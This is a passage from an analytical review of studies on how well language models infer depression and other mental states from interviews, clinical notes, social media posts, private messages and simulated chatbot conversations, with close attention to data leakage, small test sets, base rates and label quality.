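- Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, asked seven models to predict each PHQ-8 answer separately. The best, GPT-4o, chose exactly the right answer 49% of the time. Its agreement with the true answers was weak, at 0.23 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
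- Ling and Chorney (2026), in *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, tested models small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers. The best accuracy was 67.7%, slightly below the 70% that comes from flagging nobody, and they judged the models inadequate for clinical use.
- Ishikawa and Duke asked a larger open model for a probability of depression and tested it on all 275 people in E-DAIC, setting the cut-off for each person from the other 274. The model found 58 of the 86 people who screened positive and wrongly flagged 51 of the other 189. Its AUC was 0.83, but only 53% of its flags were right.

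Lin shows how much such results depend on the set-up. He combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 versions of the same test. Their AUCs on DAIC-WOZ ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75, and a paper that reports only one set-up may have a result from anywhere in that range. Reversing only the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

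The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Lin found that larger models ranked people more accurately but were no better at judging how many to flag.

### What the interviewer gives away

DAIC-WOZ transcripts contain Ellie's questions as well as the answers, and her questions depend on earlier answers. If someone tells Ellie that they have been diagnosed with depression, she may ask how long ago that was, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. Someone who says no is less likely to get those questions. A classifier trained on whole transcripts can therefore learn to associate the therapy questions with high PHQ-8 scores without learning anything about how depressed people talk.

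Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training one classifier only on Ellie's prompts and another of the same type only on the participants' words. The classifier trained on Ellie's prompts reached an F1 of 0.88 (averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups), compared with 0.85 for the one trained on the participants' words. With a second type of classifier, the gap was wider, at 0.84 against 0.72. Most of the signal came from the later part of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. When the second type was given only the first half of Ellie's prompts, its score fell to 0.60.

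Such a classifier detects that the participant has told Ellie about a diagnosis, because Ellie's next question reveals it. The classifier would not have this clue in a diary or text message, where nobody asks follow-up questions.

The problem also occurs with interviewers other than Ellie. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on E-DAIC and on ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 people diagnosed with depression by clinicians and 52 controls. The ANDROIDS interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet a classifier given only their words scored 0.98. The same type of classifier scored 0.79 when given only the participants' words.

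General models that were not trained on the labels are less exposed to this leak, because they have not learned which questions go with which scores. When Lin gave his models only the interviewer's side of DAIC-WOZ, the median AUC was 0.59, a little better than guessing. Lee and colleagues' model was given both sides of the conversation, so the interviewer's questions may have influenced its ratings. The leak probably doesn't explain most of their result, but they did not report results without the interviewer's side.

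### Notes that clinicians wrote

Clinical notes already contain a professional's judgment. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) used 77 notes that psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins had written about patients with major depression. Three other psychiatrists and GPT-4o read the notes and used the same scoring guide to rate each patient's severity from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill).

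They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, with partial credit for near misses. Kappa between any two of the psychiatrists was 0.77 to 0.78. Measured against the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings, it was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for the open model Llama 4. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o, because an average of three ratings is more reliable than a single psychiatrist's rating. GPT-4o differed from the average on 31 of the 77 notes, but by more than one point on only one. It rated patients too severely more often than too mildly (22 notes against 9), and these notes often mentioned anxiety or came from inpatient wards.

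These are the best results in this section, and they come from the easiest task. Every patient already had a diagnosis of depression, and a trained observer had asked the questions and written down what mattered, so the model had to summarize a judgment rather than infer an unstated condition. It did worse when it had less to summarize, with agreement of 0.92 on the longer half of the notes and 0.72 on the shorter half. Li and colleagues also cite work in which GPT-4o estimated severity only modestly well from primary-care notes, which contain less information about mood. The three psychiatrists saw only the notes, so the study can't show whether the ratings match what a clinician would have concluded from meeting the patient.

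### Small test sets and missing outside tests

The standard DAIC-WOZ split sets aside 35 people for developing a model, 12 of them depressed, and 47 for the final test. The labels for those 47 were not public for years, so many papers reported results on the 35. A team that tries many versions of a model and reports the best score on 35 people has partly fitted the model to those people. The effect can be large. Watawana and colleagues chose settings by the score on the 35, and their best classifier of participants' words scored 0.85 on that group but 0.59 on the 47 test participants. The version trained on Ellie's prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.62.

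Rankings of methods are also unstable. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 models on E-DAIC, first by cross-validation (holding out each group of people in turn) and then on the official test set of 56 people. The model that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the model that won the official test had ranked 41st in cross-validation. When they redrew the 56 test participants at random, the official winner stayed first only 32% of the time. A lead of a few points on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a new method is better than earlier ones.

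Having the same person in both the training and the test data also inflates accuracy, since the model may recognize the person rather than the depression. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies in which at least 6 had made this mistake and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect with DAIC-WOZ voice recordings. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test speakers did not appear in the training data. Text identifies people less directly than a voice does, but a diary writer's job, friends and favorite phrases recur across entries and could also identify the writer.

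The most demanding test of a model is to run it on data from another source. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt a published classifier that had scored an F1 of 0.95 on interviews with 78 Chinese speakers, then applied it unchanged to two other sets of Chinese interviews. On the first set, the F1 averaged over both groups was 0.27 and the AUC was 0.67, so the classifier still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but its cut-off no longer worked. On the second, the AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, depending on how severe symptoms had to be to count as a case.

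Lee and colleagues' method also worked on new interviews, which most methods have not been shown to do. But those interviews came from the same laboratory and followed the same script, with another version of Ellie asking the questions. Nobody has yet shown that the error would stay at about 3 points in a conversation where no one asks about symptoms.

### A checklist for reading such a study

1. Find out what somebody had asked the participants.
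2. Check who set the correct answers, and whether they looked at the text while doing so.
3. Count the people with the condition in the test set, not the entries or sessions. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) uses DAIC-WOZ without ten sessions that have known data faults, which leaves 14 depressed people in the test set. Each of them moves sensitivity by seven percentage points.
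4. Compare the model's accuracy with that of flagging everyone or flagging nobody, whichever is higher.
5. Check whose words the model read. If it read an interviewer's questions, look for a separate result from the participant's words alone.
6. Make sure that no participant is in both the training and the test data, and that the researchers fixed the model, the instructions and the cut-off before scoring the test set.
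7. Look for a test on another team's data. If the model needs a new cut-off there, ask how it would get one. Lin found that PHQ-8 scores from 40 local people were enough to raise average accuracy from 61% to 75%.
8. See who the people without depression are. Lin's models tracked post-traumatic stress about as closely as depression, and the two overlapped so much in these participants that the data couldn't show which one the models were detecting.
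9. Confirm that the product on offer is the one the researchers tested. When Lin ran one of his models in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed.

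## Accuracy on posts, private messages and chatbot conversations

Posts and messages contain only what the writer happened to mention, and models usually do worse on them than on interviews. Studies of real posts and messages typically report AUCs of about 0.7 and correlations with depression scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Some of the better-known figures are much higher, but they come from predicting traits other than mental states or from tests on simulated users.

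### Twitter, Facebook and text messages

De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, recruited Twitter users through a website that pays people for small online tasks. They filled in the CES-D, a 20-question depression scale, and said whether and when a doctor had diagnosed them with depression. The researchers kept 476 people and counted the 171 with high scores as depressed. Their classifier used wording, posting times and patterns of replies. For the depressed group, it used only tweets from the year before the depression began, because the aim was to predict episodes in advance. The classifier was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for labelling everyone as not depressed.

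The labels in that study are hard to interpret. The CES-D covers symptoms from the past week, but the depressed group's tweets were all posted at least three months before the group completed it. The paper also describes all 476 people as having reported a recent diagnosis. If that is correct, some of the "non-depressed" group had recently been depressed and were feeling better by the survey.

Johannes Eichstaedt and his colleagues used medical records instead. They collected the Facebook posts of 683 consenting emergency-department patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. For those 114, they used only posts from before the diagnosis. Predictions from the posts had an AUC of 0.69. In Stanford HAI's *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media* (2021), Eichstaedt writes that this roughly matches traditional screening surveys. That comparison covers only surveys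 that were also checked against medical records. Records miss people who are ill but undiagnosed, which makes any test look worse. The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95 when checked against interviews by a mental health professional.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure here because an algorithm that classified no one as depressed would be right about 85% of the time, as Eichstaedt points out in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*.

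Posts also reveal the writer's age and gender, and depression is more common in some groups than in others. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, a study of 999 patients, reports that Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 categories of illness, and that depression was among the conditions it predicted best. For depression scores, however, the improvement can be small. In *Head versus heart*, age and gender alone gave a correlation of 0.25 with depression scores, and the best text model gave 0.31. Combining them gave 0.32 and reduced the average error from 4.63 points to 4.52. Adding age and gender to the text barely improved the correlation, which suggests that the model was already inferring them from the posts. Some of the apparent ability to infer mood from text may therefore come from identifying groups in which depression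 is more common.

Other Facebook results are somewhat better. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a correlation of 0.39 among 1,000 users. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* had unusually good labels because clinicians had confirmed every diagnosis. Its algorithms could identify people with mood disorders or schizophrenia-spectrum disorders more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalization. But the comparison group were healthy volunteers, who are easier to distinguish from patients than people with milder or different problems.

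Private text messages have given similar results to public posts. For 16 weeks, an app on the phones of 219 US adults converted their text messages into anonymized scores for sentiment and wording, and regularly prompted them to complete the PHQ-8. A classifier that used only the message scores had an AUC of 0.72 for depression at the end of the study. Adding phone sensor data raised it to 0.76. Women, white people and people who already reported depression were overrepresented, so the result may not carry over to other groups, particularly because the link between language and depression differs by race.

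Simple sentiment scores, which rate how positive or negative a text's words are, can be only weakly related to depression. Rutter, Edinger and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* (August 2026), applied one to public posts by adults aged 50 and over. Among 210 users of Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter, the correlation between ever having been diagnosed with depression and posting more negatively was only 0.16. Someone who was depressed at 25 and well at 60 would count as a case in this analysis. Among 688 Reddit users, the link between sentiment and current symptoms was small and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

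### Why the 85% figure is not about mental states

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) report a much higher figure in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users, and its first guess about the writer's traits was right 85.5% of the time. The traits were location, place of birth, age, sex, relationship status, education, occupation and income. None was a mental state, so the figure doesn't measure how well GPT-4 detects depression.

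The 85.5% also covers only traits that a careful reader could work out, so it isn't GPT-4's accuracy on Reddit users in general. The researchers had no independent information about the writers. They set the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, which GPT-4 did not see. They then kept only the 1,066 answers they were at least "quite certain" of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible answers (eight traits for each of 520 people). The result doesn't show how GPT-4 would do with a writer who had left no good clues.

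Testing a depression model only on writers whom a reader had confidently classified would leave out people who are hard to classify, and they are likely to produce many of the errors.

There are also reasons to expect mental states to be harder to infer. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains of waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver used in Melbourne, so the commuter probably lives there. A commuter who complains of being exhausted could be depressed, overworked or ill. Mental states also change. An episode of depression may begin and end within a few months of a long posting history, whereas place of birth is fixed, so a clue from any year is useful. Even among the eight traits, GPT-4 did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and worst on education (68%) and income (63%).

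The finding on speed and cost is more relevant to mental states. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 did the work 240 times faster than human readers and at a hundredth of the cost. Anyone can now cheaply guess which of 10,000 forum members are depressed, even if many of the guesses are wrong.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out its user's age, sex and place of residence. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. The experiment again left out mental states, but it shows how a chatbot can make ordinary conversation more revealing. A chatbot that kept steering the conversation toward sleep and energy would be conducting something close to a clinical interview without the user knowing.

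### Simulated conversations with a support chatbot

To measure how much chatbot conversations reveal about users, researchers need both the conversations and accurate information about those users. Wang and colleagues knew of no public dataset with both, so they created one from the US government's National Health Interview Survey. They took 240 people's answers, 80 from each of three levels of distress on the K6 scale (low, moderate and serious). Each person's profile had 21 attributes, including age, occupation, mental health conditions, counseling and how depressed the person had felt.

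The experiment had three steps:

1. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the person in the profile and talked to a chatbot about a difficult period. Its instructions were to write briefly and casually, and to treat personal information as private by default.
2. A second model, GPT-5.4, played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The simulated user sent 12 messages on average.
3. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and gave up to three ranked guesses for every attribute it found evidence of.

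The model found evidence of nine attributes per conversation on average, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of them. Like the Reddit figure, this percentage excludes attributes the model did not guess. Across all 21 attributes, its first guesses were right for 33%, or about seven per profile. The share rose to 41% when a correct answer in any of its three guesses counted.

The researchers considered six attributes especially sensitive: mental health conditions, K6 level, counseling in the past year, current counseling, how depressed the person felt and how often. The model correctly inferred at least one of them in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 108 (45%).

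In both counts, the model is right if any of its three guesses is correct, which makes some of the six trivial. The K6 had only three levels, so three different guesses must include the correct one, and the model was counted as right in 229 of the 230 conversations where it guessed. The survey question on how depressed the person felt also has three answers ("a little", "a lot" and somewhere in between), and accuracy on it was 99.5% by the same measure.

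If only first guesses count, at least 92.5% of conversations would still expose something sensitive, because the model's first guess about mental health conditions was right in 222 of them. But the share exposing all six could be no higher than 32%, because its first guess about how often the person felt depressed was right in only 77.

The study also doesn't separate what the simulated users said outright from what the model inferred. A user who mentions a therapist has disclosed counseling, so identifying it takes no psychological insight. The K6 level is a better test of mental-state inference, because people rarely state a questionnaire score. The model's first guess at that level was right 64.8% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. It was still wrong more than a third of the time, even though the simulated user had been given the K6 result and told to let it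 shape the conversation.

### What happens with real disclosure rates

Wang and colleagues calculate the expected exposure of an attribute with a simple formula:

exposure = disclosure rate × accuracy

The disclosure rate is the share of conversations in which the model found evidence of the attribute, and accuracy is the share of those in which its guess was right. For how depressed the person felt, the model found evidence in 206 of 240 conversations, a rate of 0.858. Its first guess was right in 72.8% of them:

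0.858 × 0.728 = 0.62

So about 62 of every 100 simulated conversations exposed the person's level of depression.

The researchers also ran the model on transcripts of real counseling sessions. The total amount of information was almost the same, with evidence of 9.1 attributes per session compared with 9.0 in the simulation. The mix was very different, though. The model found evidence of how depressed the client felt in only 27.4% of the real sessions. If its accuracy stayed the same, exposure would fall by more than two-thirds:

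0.274 × 0.728 = 0.20

The same calculation for other attributes shows that the simulation overstates the exposure of mental health and understates that of basic personal details. The last column is hypothetical because it applies the accuracy from the simulation to the real disclosure rates.

| Attribute | Disclosure rate, simulated | Disclosure rate, real | First-guess accuracy | Exposure, simulated | Exposure at real rate |
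|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How depressed | 0.858 | 0.274 | 72.8% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| How often depressed | 0.633 | 0.344 | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| K6 level | 0.958 | 0.481 | 64.8% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Mental health conditions | 0.975 | 0.575 | 94.9% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.471 | 0.877 | 86.7% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Sex | 0.254 | 0.858 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Nobody can check the last column because the real transcripts came without client profiles. Accuracy might well be lower for real people. The simulated users wrote more absolutist words, negative words and hedges than the real clients, and their emotional tone varied much less between messages. The model playing the user exaggerated how distressed people are thought to write, and a second model trained on similar text may recognize this more easily than real clients' writing.

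Disclosure rates would probably fall further outside counseling. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may give no evidence of depression at all, and the formula then gives an exposure close to zero, however good the model is. Conversely, people who use a mental health app talk about their mood a great deal. That may be why Tieleman and colleagues got a correlation of 0.67 with PHQ-9 scores from real conversations on such an app, about twice what researchers have got from Facebook posts. (Their model had also been trained for the task.)

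Wang and colleagues found that exposure was 40% to 41% of the profile at all three levels of distress. Exposure includes correctly recovering "low distress" or "not in counseling", so these similar rates don't mean that the model found equal amounts of distress. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more, with length explaining about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model could guess.

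### Instagram messages from 80 teenagers

Ding and colleagues tested their methods on real private messages from the de-identified Instagram archives of 80 teenagers, who came from a larger study of depression and suicide risk in pediatric clinics. The archives contained 2.4 million messages. Because the messages were private, the researchers used only open-weight models, which they could run inside their own secure system. They used ten such models to predict each teenager's scores on eight questionnaires, based on the past month's messages.

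The clinics had screened the teenagers for depression with a version of the PHQ-9, but the researchers did not ask the models to predict that score. Of the eight questionnaires, the closest to a measure of depression asked how often the teenagers communicated online about mental health difficulties, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, either their own or their friends'.

These results are for the search method that used everyday templates. Closeness is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range. The next column gives the share of predictions in the same quarter of the scale as the true score.

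| Questionnaire | Closeness | Same quarter of the scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about mental health | 82% | 51% | 0.38 |
| Online discrimination | 87% | 61% | 0.31 |
| Bullying and other bad experiences with peers | 92% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Sleep disturbed by social media | 74% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Belonging | 76% | 31% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | 51% | −0.14 |
| Perceived support | 69% | 26% | −0.22 |
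| Problematic internet use | 74% | 36% | −0.23 |

The method based on structured notes gave the same pattern, with correlations of 0.30 for talk about mental health, −0.10 for perceived support and −0.12 for belonging. With only about 80 teenagers, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the true values of the negative ones may be zero. The results give no evidence that the models could tell which teenagers felt supported.

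A closeness of 83% is compatible with a negative correlation because closeness measures how far predictions are from the actual scores on average, while correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher scores. Suppose five teenagers score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that predicts 60 for everyone is off by 12 points on average, which gives a closeness of 88%, even though it doesn't distinguish between them at all. A model that predicts 64, 62, 60, 58 and 56 has a closeness of about 86%, but ranks them in reverse order. Both models achieve high closeness because their predictions stay near the middle of the scale, where most people score.

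The results were similar for the questionnaire on comparing oneself with others. The models' predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores and tended very slightly in the wrong direction, so the 83% on its own overstates how well the models could assess these teenagers. The 90% for experiences with peers may be misleading too. If most of the teenagers reported few such experiences, a model could usually land in the right quarter by predicting a low score for everyone.

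### What the messages could and could not show

The three questionnaires with clearly positive correlations ask about events that messages can record. The archive may contain an insult sent to a teenager, an argument about someone blocking them, or a conversation about mental health. The best result in the study is therefore closer to counting disclosures than to inferring an unstated condition.

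The other five depend more on what the teenager felt or thought. To see how the models handled this, Ding and colleagues analyzed 204 of the explanations that the models wrote while making predictions, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. They found three recurring kinds of error.

The first error was confusing who an event had happened to. An explanation could cite a remark about one person's race or weight as evidence that someone else had suffered discrimination. The more accurate explanations correctly identified who had said what about whom.

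The second was to treat visible behavior as proof of a feeling. One model predicted a support score of 3.8 for a teenager whose own score was 0, based on friends listening and offering practical help. Another predicted the maximum belonging score of 7 for a teenager who had scored 2, based on affectionate emojis and frequent chats. Receiving plenty of support may even be a sign that someone is struggling, since people offer more help to a friend who seems to need it.

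The third was to treat missing evidence as evidence that a problem was absent. One model searched for signs that social media made a teenager anxious or got in the way of other activities, found none, and predicted a score of 0, but the teenager's actual score was 3.33. In several cases, the models' output mentioned that the evidence was missing but still gave a low score.

The ten models here were smaller than the best commercial ones, so a stronger model might make fewer errors of the first kind. It could also learn to give no answer when it is uncertain. But it can't infer a feeling that left no trace in the messages. About 14% of the messages were photos, videos, calls and other items whose content was not given to the models, and these may have contained some of the missing information.

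Other studies also suggest that how people feel about their relationships is hard to infer. Among the attributes it guessed in at least 100 conversations, Wang and colleagues' model did worst on how often the person received social or emotional support. It got 40% of first guesses right. In *Head versus heart*, Facebook posts predicted loneliness with a correlation of 0.20, less well than they predicted depression.

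It is unknown where depression would fall in the table. Most of the PHQ-9 asks about experiences such as low mood, loss of interest and feeling like a failure, which a person may never mention to friends. That would put depression nearer to belonging than to bullying. However, the Facebook studies found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with depression scores. They trained their models on labeled examples from many people, and a trained model can use faint patterns in wording that are unrelated to any particular event. The Instagram study used general models without such training.

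### Suicidal thoughts in posts and messages

None of the studies in this section measured how accurately a model can tell from ordinary posts that a writer is suicidal. The meaning of any such figure would depend on the labels, which He and colleagues found come from the platform itself in most social media studies. A model that scores well when the label is membership of a forum on suicidal thoughts can recognize posts from that forum, and one that scores well against a reader's ratings of each post agrees with that reader. Neither kind of label involves asking the writers whether they were thinking of suicide, or following them to see who later made an attempt.

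The Instagram study shows how a model can go wrong even when the text plainly contains suicidal language. When the models predicted how much a teenager talked about mental health, mentions of suicidal thoughts were the most common type of evidence they cited, at 29%. In one case, a model combined several such mentions with the teenager's replies to friends who were confiding in them, and predicted a score of 3.5, although the teenager had reported 0.

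Ding and colleagues count this as an error in attributing the messages and in judging how frequent they were. The same error would be more serious in systems that look for suicide risk, including those that chatbot companies run on live conversations. A teenager who spends the evening talking a friend through a crisis will have many messages containing suicidal language. A system that counts this language without tracking whose thoughts it describes could flag the teenager, and could miss the friend if the friend's account contains only a few short messages.

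## What a test score says about one person

A published accuracy figure describes how a model did across a group of people. Someone looking at one flagged person needs the positive predictive value, which also depends on how common depression is among the people tested.

### Turning a score into a probability

Suppose an organization runs a model on messages from 10,000 adults, 8% of whom are depressed. The model's sensitivity is 0.76, the pooled figure from Fisher and colleagues. They did not pool specificity, but their pooled balanced accuracy of 0.71 implies a specificity of 0.66 (2 × 0.71 − 0.76). The two pooled figures come from different sets of studies, so this example is illustrative and does not estimate any real product's performance.

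| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 608 | 3,128 | 3,736 |
| Not flagged | 192 | 6,072 | 6,264 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,736 people the model flags, 608 are depressed, so the positive predictive value is about 16% and about five in six flagged people are not depressed. A flag doubles the chance that a person is depressed, from 8% to 16%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 3%.

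The 8% is close to the current US figure. The *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) from SAMHSA, the US mental health and substance abuse agency, estimates from a yearly survey that 7.4% of adults had a major depressive episode in 2025, down from 8.2% in 2024. Those figures count anyone who had an episode in the previous 12 months. Fewer people are depressed on any one day, so a flag for current depression would be right even less often.

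Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Case (10,000 people) | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 608 | 3,128 | 16% |
| US adolescents | 15.1% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 1,148 | 2,887 | 28% |
| Much better model | 8% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 608 | 460 | 57% |
| Original model, stricter cut-off | 8% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 240 | 460 | 34% |
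| Rare outcome | 0.5% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 38 | 3,383 | 1% |
| Rare outcome, much better model | 0.5% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 38 | 498 | 7% |

Raising the specificity to 0.95 while keeping the sensitivity at 0.76 would increase the positive predictive value to 57%. An organization can't do this just by raising the cut-off, because a stricter cut-off also misses more depressed people. If the scores of depressed and non-depressed people follow bell curves of equal width, the original model has an AUC of about 0.79 and would find only 30% of depressed people at a specificity of 0.95. Keeping the sensitivity at 0.76 would require an AUC of about 0.95, which the PHQ-9 reached by asking people about their symptoms.

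The rare outcome represents something like a suicide attempt. SAMHSA (2026) estimates that 0.9% of US adults attempted suicide in 2025, so 0.5% is roughly the share who would do so in six or seven months. The model would flag 3,421 people, of whom 38 would attempt suicide, and it would miss another 12 who would. The sensitivity and specificity in this example come from research on depression, so it shows only the effect of rarity. Even the much better model would be wrong about 93% of the people it flagged.

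Dividing sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives a quick way to apply a published score to a person whose starting probability is not 8%. Here the result is 2.2 (0.76 ÷ 0.34), and a flag multiplies the odds of depression by that number. If the relative who received the Sunday message already thought there was a 30% chance that the sender was depressed, the odds were 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 2.2 gives a probability of about 49%. This works only if the 30% came from something other than the message, such as how the sender seemed at Christmas. Otherwise, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

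### How much depends on the choice of model

These calculations are for one fixed model, but another model with a similar score may flag different people. Lin compared pairs of set-ups that each had an AUC of at least 0.70 on the same interviews. On average, the two set-ups in a pair gave opposite decisions for 40% of the participants. None of the 189 participants got the same decision from all 880 set-ups. Half of the set-ups flagged one person whose PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the cut-off of 10.

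The disagreement extended beyond borderline cases. A set-up with an AUC of at least 0.70 still flagged about 35% of people with few or no symptoms (PHQ-8 scores of 4 or less).

Most of the disagreement between set-ups came from some flagging far more people than others, so Lin made each one flag the same number. Two set-ups still gave different results for 18% of participants, and 30% of the people flagged by one were not flagged by the other. Whether a person is flagged therefore depends partly on the choice of software.

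A cautious system might decide only the clear cases. Lin tried this by keeping only the people for whom at least 80% of the recalibrated set-ups gave the same result. That left 71% of participants, and the majority result was correct for 86% of them, compared with 78% of all participants. But such a system would give no answer for nearly half of the people it was meant to find. It left 21 of the 45 people who had screened positive undecided, compared with 22 of the 104 who had screened negative.

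### Why a weak test can still be worth buying

A test that is usually wrong about the people it flags can still be useful for sorting a large group. Suppose a charity has 1,000 counseling places and uses the original model, with the same bell curves, to offer them to the people with the highest scores. About 300 of those people would be depressed, compared with 80 if the charity chose 1,000 people at random.

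The same arithmetic applies to a seller. Suppose contacting a person costs $1 and each depressed person contacted brings in $5 on average. Contacting a random 1,000 people loses $600, while contacting the 1,000 on the list makes $500. The seller profits without knowing which people on the list are depressed, even though 70% of them are not.

Two equally profitable lists could also contain quite different people. When Lin's set-ups each picked the top tenth of participants, 46% of the people on one list were missing from another. Which list is used makes no difference to the seller, but it matters a good deal to someone who is on only one of them.

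Researchers also use language to compare places or periods, which doesn't require judging any individual. Mayor and Bietti, in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, averaged about 30 million tweets by US county and found more words associated with depression in more deprived counties. Averaging largely cancels out random errors about individuals, but it doesn't remove errors that run in the same direction for a whole group. A county's average also doesn't show which residents are depressed.

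An organization can correct for a model's known error rates when estimating how common depression is in a group. The original model flags 34% of people who are not depressed and 76% of those who are, so if it flags 37.4% of a town, about 8% of the town must be depressed. But small errors in those rates can change the estimate a lot. If the model really flagged 36% of people who are not depressed, the same 37.4% would imply that only 3.4% of the town is depressed. Comparisons between groups can also be wrong. Women in Lin's data reported slightly more symptoms than men, though the difference was not statistically significant, and 16% of the set-ups showed the reverse.

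### What the labels leave out

Every percentage above was calculated as if the labels used to test the model were correct. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions in text. In 68% of them, the researchers devised their own way of deciding who had the condition or didn't say how they decided. Only 17 studies reported that trained clinicians had provided the labels.

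Self-declared diagnoses, a common substitute, can also put depressed people in the comparison group. Bleuze and colleagues describe a widely used Reddit dataset with 137 "depressed" users and 755 controls. Writing "I think I have depression" did not count as declaring a diagnosis, and the controls included some people who posted in a depression forum without declaring one. If a model flags one of those people, the result counts as a false positive even though the person may be depressed, so the measured specificity could be too low.

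Some studies don't separate depression from low mood. Bleuze and colleagues quote one that describes its task as discovering the user's mood, and they found another whose guidelines for rating depression were about suicidal thoughts. Tuck and colleagues similarly caution that the negative tone they had linked to depressive symptoms might equally reflect anxiety or a gloomy temperament.

A model may be detecting topic rather than illness, even when the labels come from a proper questionnaire. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. A "mirror" test uses the same diagnostic criteria to prompt the person's words and to define the correct answer, and models can score almost perfectly on it. In the other kind, people talked more broadly about their lives, and models were less accurate about individual symptoms,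 though still fairly good. The paper treats the near-perfect scores as closer to a measure of consistency, since the model is mostly repeating answers the person has already given. Those scores are therefore not useful for judging how a model would do on ordinary messages.

How much a person says can affect the result. In Lin's interviews, people who talked more got more flags than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. Visible behavior can also mislead. The models that Ding and colleagues tested treated friendly messages as proof that a teenager felt supported.

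A label can also outlast the condition, because it stays in a file until someone deletes it. SAMHSA estimates that 63.8 million US adults think they have had a mental health problem at some point, and 69% of them consider themselves recovered or in recovery, though the survey did not define "recovery". Only three of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed raised the problem of judging people from data about one point in time.

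Moving a model to a new setting adds further error. People write differently on a professional network, in a gaming forum and in a family group chat, so a cut-off that suits one may flag far too many people in another. Lin found a large shift even between two similar sets of interviews. He measured how much each set-up overestimated symptoms in the first set and subtracted that amount from its estimates in the second. In the second set, 34% of people screened positive, while the median share flagged was 51% before the correction and 23% after it. Cut-offs chosen to flag the right share of people did better, flagging 37%.

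The language of the request can also affect the rating. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o sorted matched English and Chinese posts into four levels of depression severity. Its accuracy was similar in both languages (45% and 43%), but it was less likely to choose the more severe levels with Chinese prompts. Two people who wrote the same thing could therefore get different ratings, and the overall accuracy would not show this.

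### When the signs depend on race

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether language reveals depression equally well in Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, and matched the two groups by age and gender. About three-quarters were women. Everyone completed the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates.

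The researchers trained one model on the White participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text from the Black participants, then tested each model on people from both groups who were left out of its training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, first for models that used words, phrases and topics, then for models that used embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

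| Model | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics, trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT, trained on White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT, trained on Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

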